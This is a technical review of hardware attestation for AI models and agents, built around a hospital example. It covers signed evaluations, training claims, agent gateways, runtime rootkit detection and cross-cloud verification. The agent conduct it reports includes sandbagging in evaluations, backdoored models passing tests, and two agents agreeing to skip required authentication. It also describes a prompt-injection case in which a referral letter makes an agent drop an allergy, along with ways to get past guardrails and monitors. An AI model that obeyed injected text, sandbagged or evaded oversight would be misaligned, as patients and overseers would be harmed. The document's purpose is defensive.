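| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

By the paper's figures, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU (5.80 ÷ 0.12). The introduction gives 21.7 times, but that ratio compares an ordinary CPU with the GPU. Most of the enclave's cost comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect hardware with a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and the 4–8% slowdown measured on an H100 suggests that it could be far lower.

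The signed accuracy of 51.4%, measured on 500 questions, has a margin of sampling error of about ±4.4 percentage points, and signing the score doesn't reduce it. The signature also doesn't show how many times the developer ran the test. The model picks its words partly at random, so its score can vary between runs, and a developer could repeat the test and publish only the best score unless the auditor requires every run to appear in the log.

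A more serious problem arises when the developer deploys a different version of the model from the one tested. In an optional first step, a TEE quantises the model and signs a statement linking the quantised version to the original. The developer can then test the quantised version and offer users the original. Schnabl and colleagues treat the quantised version's score as a valid approximation of the original's, but their own 4-bit and 16-bit versions differ by 7.5 points in accuracy. The hospital should insist on a score for the exact version it will use.

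A model may also behave differently during a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite earlier work on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. A backdoored model would pass any test that lacks its trigger.

TEEs can sign records of everyday work in the same way. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up, then signs a record for each answer that covers the model's hash, the system prompt, the input and the output. Bicakci adds the scoring rubric and keeps hashes of an applicant's document before and after cleaning. If a patient disputed a discharge letter, the hospital could use such a record to show which model had written it and from which notes, but a doctor would still have to judge whether the letter was medically right.

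### Claims about training

Checking how a developer trained a model is much harder than checking a test, because training can take months on thousands of processors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware mechanisms that governments might use to oversee AI and rates how close each one is to use. Three are relevant here:

| Mechanism | How it would work | Rating |
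|---|---|---|
| TEEs | The hardware signs statements about a job, such as which test the developer ran or that the training data excluded a banned dataset | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | The developer saves copies of the weights and the order of the data, and an inspector repeats parts of the training to see whether they match | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | A separate chip in a tamper-resistant case records the computation, data hashes and training methods | Requires R&D |

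Ansari rates attested evaluations as "requires R&D", a label for plausible ideas without working prototypes. This is too pessimistic, since Schnabl and colleagues have built a prototype, although the rating refers to systems strong enough for regulators to rely on. Ansari also writes that confidential GPUs can't yet work together on one job, but a single confidential VM can now use eight. That is still far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that train a leading model, so the underlying objection holds.

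Proof of training is also difficult because repeated calculations may not match exactly. Liu and Tsai found that a single compiler setting could change the output of quantisation, which is a far shorter calculation than training. An inspector would have to allow for small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within that allowance.

Negative claims are the hardest to check. Suppose a developer says it trained the hospital's model without any patient records. A TEE could hash every file that one training job read, and an auditor could search those files for patient records. But the developer might have started from weights that an earlier, unrecorded job had trained on patient data. To rule this out, the auditor would need evidence for every job back to the first random weights, and would have to know that no computation was missing from the record. The guarantee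 processor is meant to provide that accounting, but its designers expect strong physical protection to take several years. For now, the hospital can get a signed statement about the training data and hold the developer to it, but has no way to verify it.

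## What can be attested about an AI agent

The hospital can hash the agent's program and the model's weights before the first patient record arrives, but not the referral letters the agent will read later, the notes it will keep in its memory, or the replies it will get from tools and other agents. The model uses all of this text to choose its next step. The developer of an ordinary server program decides in advance which actions its input can trigger, whereas an agent may find new instructions in a document and follow them.

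Evidence about an agent has to answer four separate questions:

| Question | Possible evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which code runs? | Launch measurement and hashes of the agent's program | The program may call an unknown model on another server |
| Which model answers? | Hash of the weights that measured software loaded | The agent may be working for the wrong person |
| On whose authority does it act? | A signed grant that names a doctor and the permitted actions | The agent may use a permitted action harmfully |
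| What did it do? | A signed log of tool calls and results | The log may be an accurate record of a bad letter |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that most agent credentials authenticate a token or a running process (as SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity, does) but not the model, its instructions or its next action. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks more of the agent, using a monitor that compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved values just before each run. However, these checks happen inside a simulation and produce no signed evidence, so a remote customer couldn't verify them.

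### Omega: many agents in one confidential VM

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe Omega, a system that produces evidence about an agent's code, model and actions together. The obvious design would give every agent its own confidential VM, but such a VM took about 18 seconds to start in their tests, and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 per server. Omega puts many agents in one VM and separates them using SEV-SNP's privilege levels:

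| Privilege level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | A small monitor with a virtual TPM |
| 1 | The platform software and an orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their actions |
| 2 | The agents and the language model, each in its own sandbox |

Before sending any data, the user attests the platform once:

1. While the VM starts, the monitor checks the firmware and platform software against reference values that it carries. AMD's launch measurement covers the monitor, so it also covers those values.
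2. The platform software attests the GPU and opens an encrypted session with it.
3. The user sends a nonce.
4. The platform creates a temporary key pair for a key exchange. It then requests an AMD report that covers the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of the new public key.
5. The user checks the CPU report, the GPU report and the virtual TPM's measurements, then completes the key exchange. The resulting shared key encrypts the user's later requests.

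Two SHA-256 hashes fill the report's 64-byte field, so an implementation would have to hash the three values in step 4 together. The key exchange also stops a relay attack, because a server in the middle doesn't have the VM's private key. The nonce shows only that the CPU report is recent, because the platform collected the GPU's report at start-up. The user therefore relies on the measured platform software to keep using the GPU it checked.

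### Differential attestation

Measuring everything again for each task would be slow. Omega measures the lasting parts once, stores the results in protected memory, and adds only what is new. The report for one task combines:

- the stored measurements of the agent's code, the model, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model) and the developer's policy
- new measurements of the user's request, the user's policy and the result
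- the nonce that came with the request.

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. If the hospital wanted 100 letters and repeated every measurement each time, attestation would take

100 × (8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 0.2) = 2,570 s, or about 43 minutes.

With differential attestation it would take

8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 100 × 0.2 = 45.5 s.

The stored measurements describe the parts as Omega loaded them, so if an attacker changed the agent in memory after the tenth letter, the remaining 90 reports would not show it. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving as measured and do not try to defend against an attacker compromising it later.

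A proof of Omega's protocol in Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, shows that when a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega platform computed the result with the required code, model and policy, and the attacker learned neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that AMD's and NVIDIA's evidence is sound, but attacks such as Fabricked have shown that it isn't for some AMD servers. The proof also assumes a secure connection to the registry from which Omega fetches agents and models.

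### Rules for tools and data

An agent usually reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software, and it may contact other agents through a similar standard called A2A. Omega's orchestrator intercepts both kinds of message and compares them with a policy. The policy can restrict the destination, the function, its arguments and the number of calls, or require the user's approval. The hospital might write:

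> Allow save_draft only for the current patient, and at most once per request.

The check runs outside the agent, so a hostile document can't cause the agent to turn it off. Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack, including leaking files and repeating a purchase, on the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a policy, depending on the kind of attack, and none succeeded with one.

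That result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the policies, and the tools were simulated. The defence against an attack that changed the amount of a money transfer was to ask the user for confirmation, which a hurried user might give. The tests show that Omega enforces the rules it has, but the hospital would still have to work out which rules it needs. If somebody misspelled save_draft in the rule that limits calls, the count could stay at zero and the limit would never apply, even though the policy's hash matched.

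Blocking the attack also did not fully restore the agent's usefulness. The table shows how often each model made the correct tool call:

| Model | No attack | Attack, no policy | Attack, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

### What Omega's evaluation leaves untested

The prototype ran on an AMD server with one NVIDIA H100, but it lacked the design's trusted boot and isolation between privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues separately measured how long switching between levels takes and estimated that it would add at most 0.03% to the total time. The design's overhead therefore looks acceptable, but nobody has yet tested whether it keeps a hostile agent away from the orchestrator.

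Omega took 5–20% less time per turn than running each agent in its own confidential VM, and used about a tenth of the memory. On average, it performed 7% worse than ordinary VMs and 36% worse than containers, although the paper's introduction says it matches non-confidential systems. These figures exclude the time spent measuring components. A policy check took about 40 ms, compared with 1.67 seconds for a typical request to the model.

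### Proving that a guardrail ran

Omega's hashes help only if the hospital knows what they stand for, but a supplier may want to keep its agent's prompts secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that an auditor could inspect the secret code and link the audit to the code's hash. The hospital could then recognise the audited version without seeing it, but would have to trust the auditor.

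Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, avoid the auditor by attesting only a public part of the system. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls and blocks those it judges unsafe. Their system works like this:

1. The developer publishes a wrapper program that contains the guardrail.
2. A TEE loads the wrapper and measures it. The measurement is *m*.
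3. The wrapper loads the secret agent, which the TEE does not measure, and passes the agent's messages through the guardrail.
4. For a question *x* and a response *r*, the wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The TEE signs a document that contains *m* and *d*.
5. The user calculates the expected *m* from the published code, recomputes *d*, and checks the signature.

The team ran an agent called OpenClaw this way in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The user's check caught every simple fraud they tried: 10 modified guardrails, 100 altered documents and 100 altered responses. A malicious developer has better options, though:

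- **Getting past the guardrail.** The guardrail is public, so the developer can practise against it until a harmful answer passes. Sometimes no practice is needed. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content.
- **Escaping from the wrapper.** A secret agent that can run commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, not executable code.
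- **Relying on a different model.** The tests used GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard through outside services. The evidence can show which service the wrapper called, but not which model answered there.
- **Reusing an answer.** The chat demonstration leaves the question out of *d*, so a developer could attach a genuine answer to another question. Including *x* prevents this, and a nonce in the question would also rule out an old answer to the same question.

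Generating and checking answers took 25–38% longer inside the TEE. Producing the evidence took another 98 ms, and verifying it took 5 ms. The server cost $0.192 per hour, about 18 times as much as the small ordinary server that would otherwise have been enough. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. The method suits fixed rules better than language-model filters. For example, the hospital could require proof that a public program had blocked every letter containing a second patient's number.

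### TRACE: a common record format

Omega and the guardrail system each produce their own kind of report. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format for such records. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's page on the Python package index, gives a sample record with these parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's SPIFFE name |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
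| Runtime | Type of TEE and its measurement |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, and whether the system enforces them |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the tool calls, and how many there were |
| Build provenance | Where and how the software was built |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict |
| Transparency | Link to an entry in a public log |
| Key | Public key tied to the record |

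The sample covers code, model and actions, but has no field for the person who authorised the agent. The model it lists is a Claude model from Anthropic. A company that uses such a model over the internet has no weights to hash, so it would have to get the value for the weights field from the provider.

AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes the reference software, a gateway between the agent and its tools that provides the hardware link. Before accepting any calls, the gateway hashes its own code, policy and configuration and puts the digest in the TEE's hardware report. It then allows, blocks or redacts each tool call and adds the decision to a log in which every entry depends on the one before. At the end of the session, it signs the record with a key that never leaves the TEE.

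The record therefore documents the gateway much more fully than the agent. According to *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), it currently covers which tools the agent called, the policy decision on each call, and which policy was loaded, but not what happens on the tool's own server. The gateway also can't log calls that bypass it, so the hospital has to block the agent's other routes to the network.

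Several settings affect what a record is worth:

- In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs a forbidden call but still lets it through. A relying party should accept only records from the enforcing mode.
- In software mode, the gateway signs records without any hardware evidence.
- By default, the hardware evidence counts as fresh for 24 hours, and the gateway produces one record per session instead of one per call.
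- In June 2026, according to PyPI's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* (2026), the gateway looked for SEV-SNP and TDX before falling back to a TPM. The current version looks for a TPM before either of them, except on Azure's confidential VMs. A confidential VM with a virtual TPM could therefore end up with the evidence that AgenTrust itself rates as weaker. The hospital should choose the hardware type explicitly.

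The Linux Foundation (2026) took over governance of TRACE in August 2026 from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped to develop it. The foundation's announcement reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, some of which may be automated, but names no organisation that uses TRACE in production. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the Coalition for Secure AI, which had been due to host the technical work.

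TRACE is still an early version. Siddique, who works for OPAQUE, reports that TRACE's verifiers have passed tests with genuine AMD and Intel evidence but not yet with a TPM. The format already lists NVIDIA's H100 as supported, but he says the gateway's support for confidential GPUs and its links to a public log are unfinished.

### The limit: a hostile document

Prompt injection can succeed even if the hospital has all this evidence. Suppose hidden text in a referral letter says that the patient's penicillin allergy was recorded by mistake and that the discharge letter must not mention it. The agent follows this instruction and saves a draft that omits the allergy.

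| Evidence | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | Approved | Unchanged |
| Hash of the weights | Approved | Unchanged |
| Hash of the system prompt | Approved | Unchanged |
| Policy | Approved | Unchanged |
| Tool log | Empty | One permitted call to save_draft, for the right patient |

The agent passes every check while following an attacker's instructions, because no measured byte has changed. Otsuka and colleagues describe the same problem for credentials, which also remain valid during such an attack. A tool policy would have stopped the agent from emailing the record to a stranger, but it would have allowed the agent to save a draft, which is part of its job.

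Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, distinguish attesting the substrate (the hardware and code) from attesting behaviour. They argue that measuring fixed, deterministic code effectively attests its behaviour, whereas an agent's behaviour emerges as it reasons. This puts too much weight on randomness. Even if the hospital made the model fully deterministic, the hostile letter would still mislead it, in the same way every time, because the model cannot reliably separate the text it should process from the text it should obey.

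Signed records of the agent's inputs can later help an investigator trace the error to the referral letter. The individual IETF draft *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes auditable records of whole agent conversations. AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), instead checks whether an agent's observed actions fit its authorised job. It would probably still not catch the missing allergy, since writing a discharge letter fits the job.

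### Capabilities and delegated authority

The hospital can't attest the agent's judgement, so it needs evidence of how much damage a misled agent could do. Two copies of the agent may have the same code and weights even though one can only save drafts and the other can also send email. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that an agent can silently gain tools even when it runs in an attested TEE, and proposes tying its tools to its certificate.

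Attesting an agent's tools is simplest when they never change during a session. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest including the whole set of tools in the initial measurement, so that one report covers both the program and everything it can use, though they present this idea as speculative. The report would not show that the tools are suitable for the task, and it would not control what a remote database returns. A tool that reads records and a tool that sends messages may also each be harmless alone but leak a patient's history when used together.

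MCP makes narrow permissions harder to enforce. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it, because there is no separate check for each tool.

Authority becomes harder to trace when agents pass work to each other. Suppose a doctor lets the hospital's agent read record 17 and draft a letter, and the agent asks a translation agent for help. If *P*<sub>n</sub> is the set of actions permitted after *n* handovers, a safe chain requires

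*P*<sub>0</sub> ⊇ *P*<sub>1</sub> ⊇ *P*<sub>2</sub> ⊇ …

Each handover may keep or remove permissions but never add any. For example, the translation agent might get permission only to read the draft. If it then called a billing agent that could read every record on the doctor's behalf, the chain should fail.

OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, has extensions that can handle one handover of authority, with separate fields for the user and the agent. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove, three or four handovers later, which person authorised which agent to do what. No widely used token carries the whole chain of handovers in a form others can verify. Servers also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions, so a program can't reliably tell whether "view document" at one company is narrower than "read draft" at another. Evidence about the agents themselves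 doesn't cover the whole chain either. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks the model, tools and prompt of the agent it starts, but not those of agents the request reaches later.

Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the checks that agents make on each other, because the agents may skip them. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, the agents agreed that only one of them would authenticate the other, which violated their stated policy.

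Until a standard exists for longer chains, the hospital should not let other agents pass its work on. Instead, its gateway can attest each agent the task needs and give each one a separate, short-lived grant, so that every permission comes directly from the hospital.

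## Checking again after start-up

When the hospital's gateway releases a key, it relies on measurements that the server took earlier, often at start-up. Suppose the confidential VM starts at 9:00 and passes every check. The agent opens PDF files with an approved library, which has a flaw that nobody has found yet. At 10:00 it opens a referral letter that exploits the flaw, and the attack proceeds in four steps:

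1. The attacker's code runs inside the agent's own process.
2. It starts a shell, a program that accepts typed commands.
3. It uses a second flaw to take over the kernel and loads a rootkit, software that hides an intruder.
4. It sends patient records to the attacker's server.

The launch measurement keeps its 9:00 value. Asking for new evidence doesn't help by itself, because the processor would sign the same measurement again with the new nonce. The commercial network that Patidar and colleagues describe re-attests each VM about every 72 minutes. The repeat checks cover boot measurements and GPU reports, so they could reveal a GPU that had left confidential mode but would miss the rootkit.

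To detect the intruder, the hospital needs evidence that changes when the running software changes. Spina and colleagues put this evidence in the third layer of MITRE's framework and recommend collecting it every 60 seconds by default.

### Evidence from a running system

| Evidence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New entries in IMA's list | A program or library with an unapproved hash | Code that exists only in memory |
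| Hashes of kernel tables | A rootkit that changes those tables | Hooks placed elsewhere in the kernel |
| List of loaded kernel modules | An unapproved module | A module that has removed itself from the list |
| Process starts | A shell that the agent never normally uses | An attacker who stays inside an approved process |
| Outgoing connections | Traffic to an unknown server | Records sent over a permitted connection |

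IMA hashes files as programs open them, so step 1 leaves no entry. Step 2 may not leave a useful one either, because the shell is probably part of the approved image. IMA also logs an unchanged file only once between restarts. An attacker could run a program from a directory that Keylime ignores, then move it elsewhere in the same filesystem and run it again without creating a new entry. The same gap hides an old, vulnerable version of a program if IMA logged it before the administrator installed the fix. Newer Linux kernels can measure a script even when a user passes it to an interpreter, as in "python agent.py", but only if the interpreter requests the check.

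The kernel tables in step 3 include the system-call table and the interrupt descriptor table. The system-call table holds the addresses of the functions that handle system calls, which are programs' requests for services from the kernel. The interrupt descriptor table holds the addresses of those that handle hardware interrupts and errors. A rootkit can replace an address in the system-call table with that of its own function, which might then leave the attacker's files out of every directory listing. This replacement changes the table's hash.

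Linux also has debugging facilities, such as kprobes and ftrace, that attach extra code to kernel functions. Spina and colleagues warn that an attacker with enough privilege can use them to redirect the kernel without changing either table or the module list. Detecting this requires listing the active hooks and comparing them with the expected ones. The draft lets suppliers skip the comparison if they disclose the omission, so the hospital should check for that disclosure before it relies on a kernel verdict.

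The framework monitors processes and connections with eBPF sensors, which are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. They would probably detect the shell in step 2 and the unknown address in step 4. A more careful attacker could avoid both by staying inside the agent's process and sending the records to a permitted server. The attacker could also hide data in DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) describes another kind of attack, which changes only data, for instance by setting a flag that marks a user as an administrator. The sensors don't detect these attacks because they run no new code and leave the program's control flow intact.

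The record may have gaps. *eBPF Observability Tools Are Not Security Tools* (Gregg, 2023) explains that performance tools sacrifice completeness to keep their overhead low. The packet recorder tcpdump, for example, drops packets when a system is overloaded, so an attacker could cause gaps by deliberately overloading the system. A profile learned from past behaviour may also include the attack as normal if the attacker was already active during the learning period.

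Catching step 1 would require a record of how execution moves through the program (its control flow). *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) puts a small monitor inside the application's own memory and uses a recent Arm processor feature to stop the application from altering it. This monitor recorded control flow with roughly 30 to 55 times less overhead than a monitor in a separate process. However, the monitor is designed for devices such as phones and laptops, and it assumes a sound kernel, so an attacker who reached step 3 could defeat it.

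### The check inside the VM

Spina and colleagues keep the raw kernel evidence on the machine itself and send the hospital only a verdict. Their split verifier works in four steps:

1. A gatherer inside the VM collects the evidence.
2. An appraiser inside the TEE, or next to it at a higher privilege level, compares the evidence with reference values.
3. A publisher signs the verdict and sends it out.
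4. The hospital's validator receives the verdict and decides whether the machine keeps its access.

Attestation evidence covers the publisher's public key, much as it can cover a TLS key. The private key may still leak if an attacker takes over the software around it.

If the appraiser is a container in the same VM, the rootkit from step 3 controls the kernel that manages the container's memory. It can show the appraiser a clean copy of the system-call table or change the appraiser's result. If the publisher is in the same VM, the rootkit can also copy the signing key and sign "pass" every minute. The TEE doesn't prevent this, because it protects the VM from the host and the rootkit runs inside the VM.

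To guard against a dishonest publisher, the draft proposes a public transparency log of verdicts, which would expose a publisher that sent the hospital a different verdict. This works when the appraiser is honest, but if the rootkit has deceived the appraiser, the log and the publisher's messages contain the same false verdict.

A check on the kernel is therefore reliable only if it runs where the kernel can't tamper with it. On AMD servers, it can run at the VM's highest privilege level, where some designs also put a virtual TPM. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) puts a monitor there to check programs and libraries. Before making a file's code executable, the guest kernel pauses and sends a request to the monitor, which hashes the code, applies a signed policy and records the decision in a protected log. A compromised kernel can't forge an approval in that log, but it could still run a program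 without sending a request, because the design assumes that the kernel forwards every request.

The checks slow down program starts. With enforcement on, a 4 KB program took 1.11 times as long to start as normal, and a 1 MB program took 9.19 times as long, because the monitor has to hash more code. When a program loaded 16 libraries, a fast path cut the slowdown from about 2.6 times to 1.3. The fast path quickly rejects files that are certainly not on the approved list, so it doesn't speed up approved software. The delay would hardly matter for a model server that starts once and runs for weeks, but it could matter for an agent that starts a new program for every tool call.

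*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng et al., 2026) moves the check out of the VM. It runs inside the trusted manager that Arm's confidential computing design places between the VM and the untrusted hypervisor, and it reads the VM's memory directly. In a test, the team used Diamorphine, an open-source rootkit, to hide a process from the VM's ordinary tools. RealmEye found the process in the kernel's own list and flagged the two system-call entries that Diamorphine had changed, without raising any false alarms.

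The test used only one rootkit, Diamorphine, whose disguise is fairly simple. It filters what users see but leaves the kernel's process list intact, so a rootkit that edited the list could escape that check. The team had to use a simulator because no commercial hardware with Arm's design was available. Listing 50 processes took 1.2 million simulated cycles, while finding and checking the system-call table took 192 million. The simulator doesn't model caches, so these figures don't show how long a scan would take on a real server.

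Neither study reports a detection rate across many kinds of attack. The hospital's choice of processor also limits its options. Qu and colleagues describe 00SEVen, a comparable system for AMD, but know of no public work that does the same for Intel TDX.

### How long a compromised machine keeps its access

Suppose the attacker takes over the machine just after a clean report. If the next check detects the takeover and the hospital cuts off access at once, the attacker has had up to 60 seconds.

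The attacker may instead block the reports. MITRE's framework recommends that the validator withdraw trust from a machine if it receives no report for twice the reporting interval, here 2 × 60 = 120 seconds. The attacker then has up to 120 seconds before the validator stops trusting the machine, or about 60 if the takeover happens just before the next report is due.

A credential that outlives the verdict extends this time. Suppose the machine uses a one-hour credential to identify itself to the hospital's database, and it can renew the credential only while its latest verdict is "pass". During the silence window, the latest verdict is still the old "pass". The attacker can renew the credential just before the window closes and use it for another hour:

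longest exposure = silence window + credential lifetime = 120 s + 3,600 s = 62 minutes.

| What happens | Longest exposure |
|---|---|
| The next check detects the attack, and the hospital revokes all access | 60 seconds |
| The attacker blocks the reports, and the hospital revokes all access | 2 minutes |
| The next check detects the attack, but a one-hour credential stays valid | 61 minutes |
| The attacker blocks the reports, and a one-hour credential stays valid | 62 minutes |
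| The attacker forges "pass" verdicts or stays within the allowed profile | No limit |

Real exposure would be slightly longer because checks and revocations take time. A five-minute credential would cut the 62 minutes to seven. MITRE lists the remaining period as a risk that short lifetimes reduce but do not remove.

Even two minutes may be too long for patient records. At 10 MB per second, an attacker could copy 1.2 GB in that time. Revocation also can't recall a decryption key that the attacker has already copied from the VM's memory. The hospital can limit the loss by releasing a separate key for each patient's records when the agent needs it, instead of one key for the whole archive.

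Shortening the interval also carries a risk, since a missed report can cut off a healthy machine. Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation* documents an experimental mode in which machines send their own reports. The agent program reports every 60 seconds by default, but the verifier declares a failure after five times its own quote interval. That interval is two seconds by default, so a healthy machine would fail after 10 seconds, long before its next report. Raising the quote interval to 24 seconds would give the 120-second window that MITRE recommends. Even then, one crash of the agent program could use up the whole window, because the service waits 120 seconds before restarting it.

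Keylime warns that if other systems act on its results, an attacker who makes healthy machines fail its checks could set off cascading failures across a network. *PRA-TLS* notes that generating policies dynamically can reduce the false alarms that follow software updates. The hospital should therefore cut off access to records automatically but have a person review any action that would shut down many servers at once.

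MITRE's 60-second interval is only a starting point. A hospital that can't tolerate a minute's exposure should choose a shorter interval and measure how many healthy machines the change disrupts.

### Counters, reboots and extra checks

The calculation assumes that an attacker can't pass off old verdicts as new ones. Each verdict carries a counter, and the validator rejects any verdict whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. Suppose it has accepted verdict 41, a "pass", and the attacker intercepts verdict 42, a "fail". The validator would reject 41 if the attacker sent it again, and changing its number to 43 would break the signature. Without the signing key, the attacker can only withhold verdicts until the window closes.

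A reboot resets the counter, so the validator has to end the old session and require full attestation before it trusts the machine again. Otherwise, a machine that had just failed could regain access by restarting. A reboot also clears any malware that existed only in memory, but it doesn't repair the PDF library, so the same referral letter could compromise the machine again. After a failure, Spina and colleagues recommend replacing the whole deployment instead of repairing it in place. The replacement is no safer unless the hospital also installs a fixed library and updates the reference values.

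The validator can also request a check before the next one is due, for example after a security warning or just before the hospital sends a large batch of records. A nonce in the request keeps the attacker from answering with a stored verdict. The check uses the same evidence and rules as a scheduled one, so it misses the same kinds of problems.

On-demand checks can also fail if the host works with the attacker. The host relays the request, so it can signal the rootkit to restore the original system-call table until the scan is over. RealmEye's periodic mode avoids this because the trusted manager chooses the scan times and hides them from the host. A hospital that distrusts its provider should use this mode for routine checks and treat a clean on-demand result as weaker evidence.

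## Keeping attestation consistent across clusters and clouds

Suppose the hospital's agent now runs on AMD servers in the hospital's building, in Intel confidential VMs on Azure, and on a Google Cloud cluster that handles overflow. The hospital writes one policy for all three sites. Attestation is consistent if the same workload under the same policy gets the same verdict at every site, and that verdict means the same thing everywhere.

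These two conditions can fail separately. If the approved agent passes on Azure but fails in the hospital's building because somebody forgot to update a list of hashes, the verdicts differ. If it passes at both sites but the Azure verdict also depends on Microsoft's software, the matching verdicts mean different things. The second failure is harder to notice because nothing stops working.

### Evidence differs by chip and by cloud

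An AMD report and an Intel quote contain similar information but use different binary layouts, certificates and version rules, so a verifier needs separate code for each. Cloud providers also package this evidence in their own ways. On Azure, the customer receives a virtual TPM's quote, register values and event log as well as the chip's evidence. Trustee therefore treats plain TDX, plain SEV-SNP and the Azure version of each as four platforms, and it includes 11 pieces of platform-specific code in all.

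Common formats have not removed the need for vendor-specific parsing code, as *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a standard format for claims about a machine, but AMD's and Intel's server chips do not produce it. A verifier must therefore parse the chip's own format before it can issue its result as an EAT. CoRIM standardises the format of the reference values that a verifier compares with the evidence, but not the format of the evidence itself. NVIDIA's GPUs use SPDM, which adds another encoding.

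Even a single company may not use a common format consistently. According to an IETF wiki page, in April 2025 NVIDIA used CoRIM only for the manifests of its ConnectX-7 network card and an older format for all its other products. The CoRIM entry that holds the card's hashes names the vendor but not the product, so a program searching a mixed collection for ConnectX-7 values would need an adapter to find them by product.

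Platform-specific code is also a risk because it parses data that an attacker may have written. Trustee runs this code inside the verifier process, so a bug in the code for one rare chip could let an attacker approve machines of every type. Operators therefore have a reason to leave out rare platforms, and a sound machine may then fail attestation at one site because the verifier there can't read its evidence.

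### TrustMee: evidence with its own checking program

TrustMee moves the platform-specific code out of the verifier. The chip maker, or another trusted developer, writes a small checking program in WebAssembly, a portable code format that runs in a sandbox. An appraisal then works like this:

1. The attester sends its evidence and names the checking program for it. It can also attach the program and the chip maker's certificates.
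2. The verifier takes the program from its cache, from the request or from a public registry, then hashes it and checks any signature.
3. The verifier runs the program in the sandbox with a limit on computation. Programs from unknown signers get no network access.
4. The program checks the evidence's signature and certificates and returns the claims it found.
5. The verifier compares the claims with its policy, adds the program's hash and signer, and signs the result.

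An attacker could send a program that approves everything. The verifier would run it, but the policy would reject the result because the program's hash and signer are not on the approved list. The verifier also has to choose the policy independently of the program's output. Otherwise, a malicious program could select the TDX policy by falsely reporting that it had checked TDX evidence.

The team built programs for three kinds of hardware and timed them inside Trustee, with the programs already loaded.

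| Evidence | Compared with Trustee's own code | Compared with unsandboxed code using the same library |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | 3.67 times as long | 3.67 times as long |
| Intel TDX | 3.3% faster | 3.17 times as long |
| Intel SGX | 6.7% faster | 2.7 times as long |

The small gains for Intel come from a faster library, which Trustee could adopt without WebAssembly. The last column gives the real cost of the sandbox. For AMD, letting the verifier do the cryptography outside the sandbox cut the ratio to 1.47 and the added delay to under 3 ms. If Trustee's own code takes *n* milliseconds, then

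0.47 × *n* < 3, so *n* < 6.4 ms.

The fully sandboxed version therefore adds less than 2.67 × 6.4 ≈ 17 ms, which is negligible compared with the roughly one second it can take to collect evidence from a confidential VM and its GPU. Compiling a program the first time takes longer (514 ms for AMD and 272 ms for TDX), but the verifier can keep the compiled copy.

TrustMee can also make policies more uniform. Pod 3 in the earlier example failed because an administrator had edited its configuration file. Trustee's policy can check only the file's hash, but one TrustMee program reads the file's rules and lists the permitted container images, commands and debug settings as claims. This program can build on either the AMD or the Intel program, so the hospital could write the rule "no commands inside the pod" once and apply it to both chips.

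The hospital still has to decide whose checking programs to trust, and an approved program with a logical error will produce wrong verdicts for its platform. The public record for the sandbox's compiler also lists two serious flaws that could have let a program escape on ordinary PC-type processors. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues suggest keeping conventional code for the few most common chips and using TrustMee for the rest, which seems a sensible way to start.

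### Reference values multiply

A verifier that can read every format still needs to know which values to accept. *Using Recursive Attestation to Scale Trust in Modern Heterogeneous Cloud Architectures* (Jing, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a combinatorial explosion, in which every mix of hardware and software can need its own reference value. Even a VM's memory size can matter, because the host passes it to the virtual firmware as a setting that changes the boot measurements.

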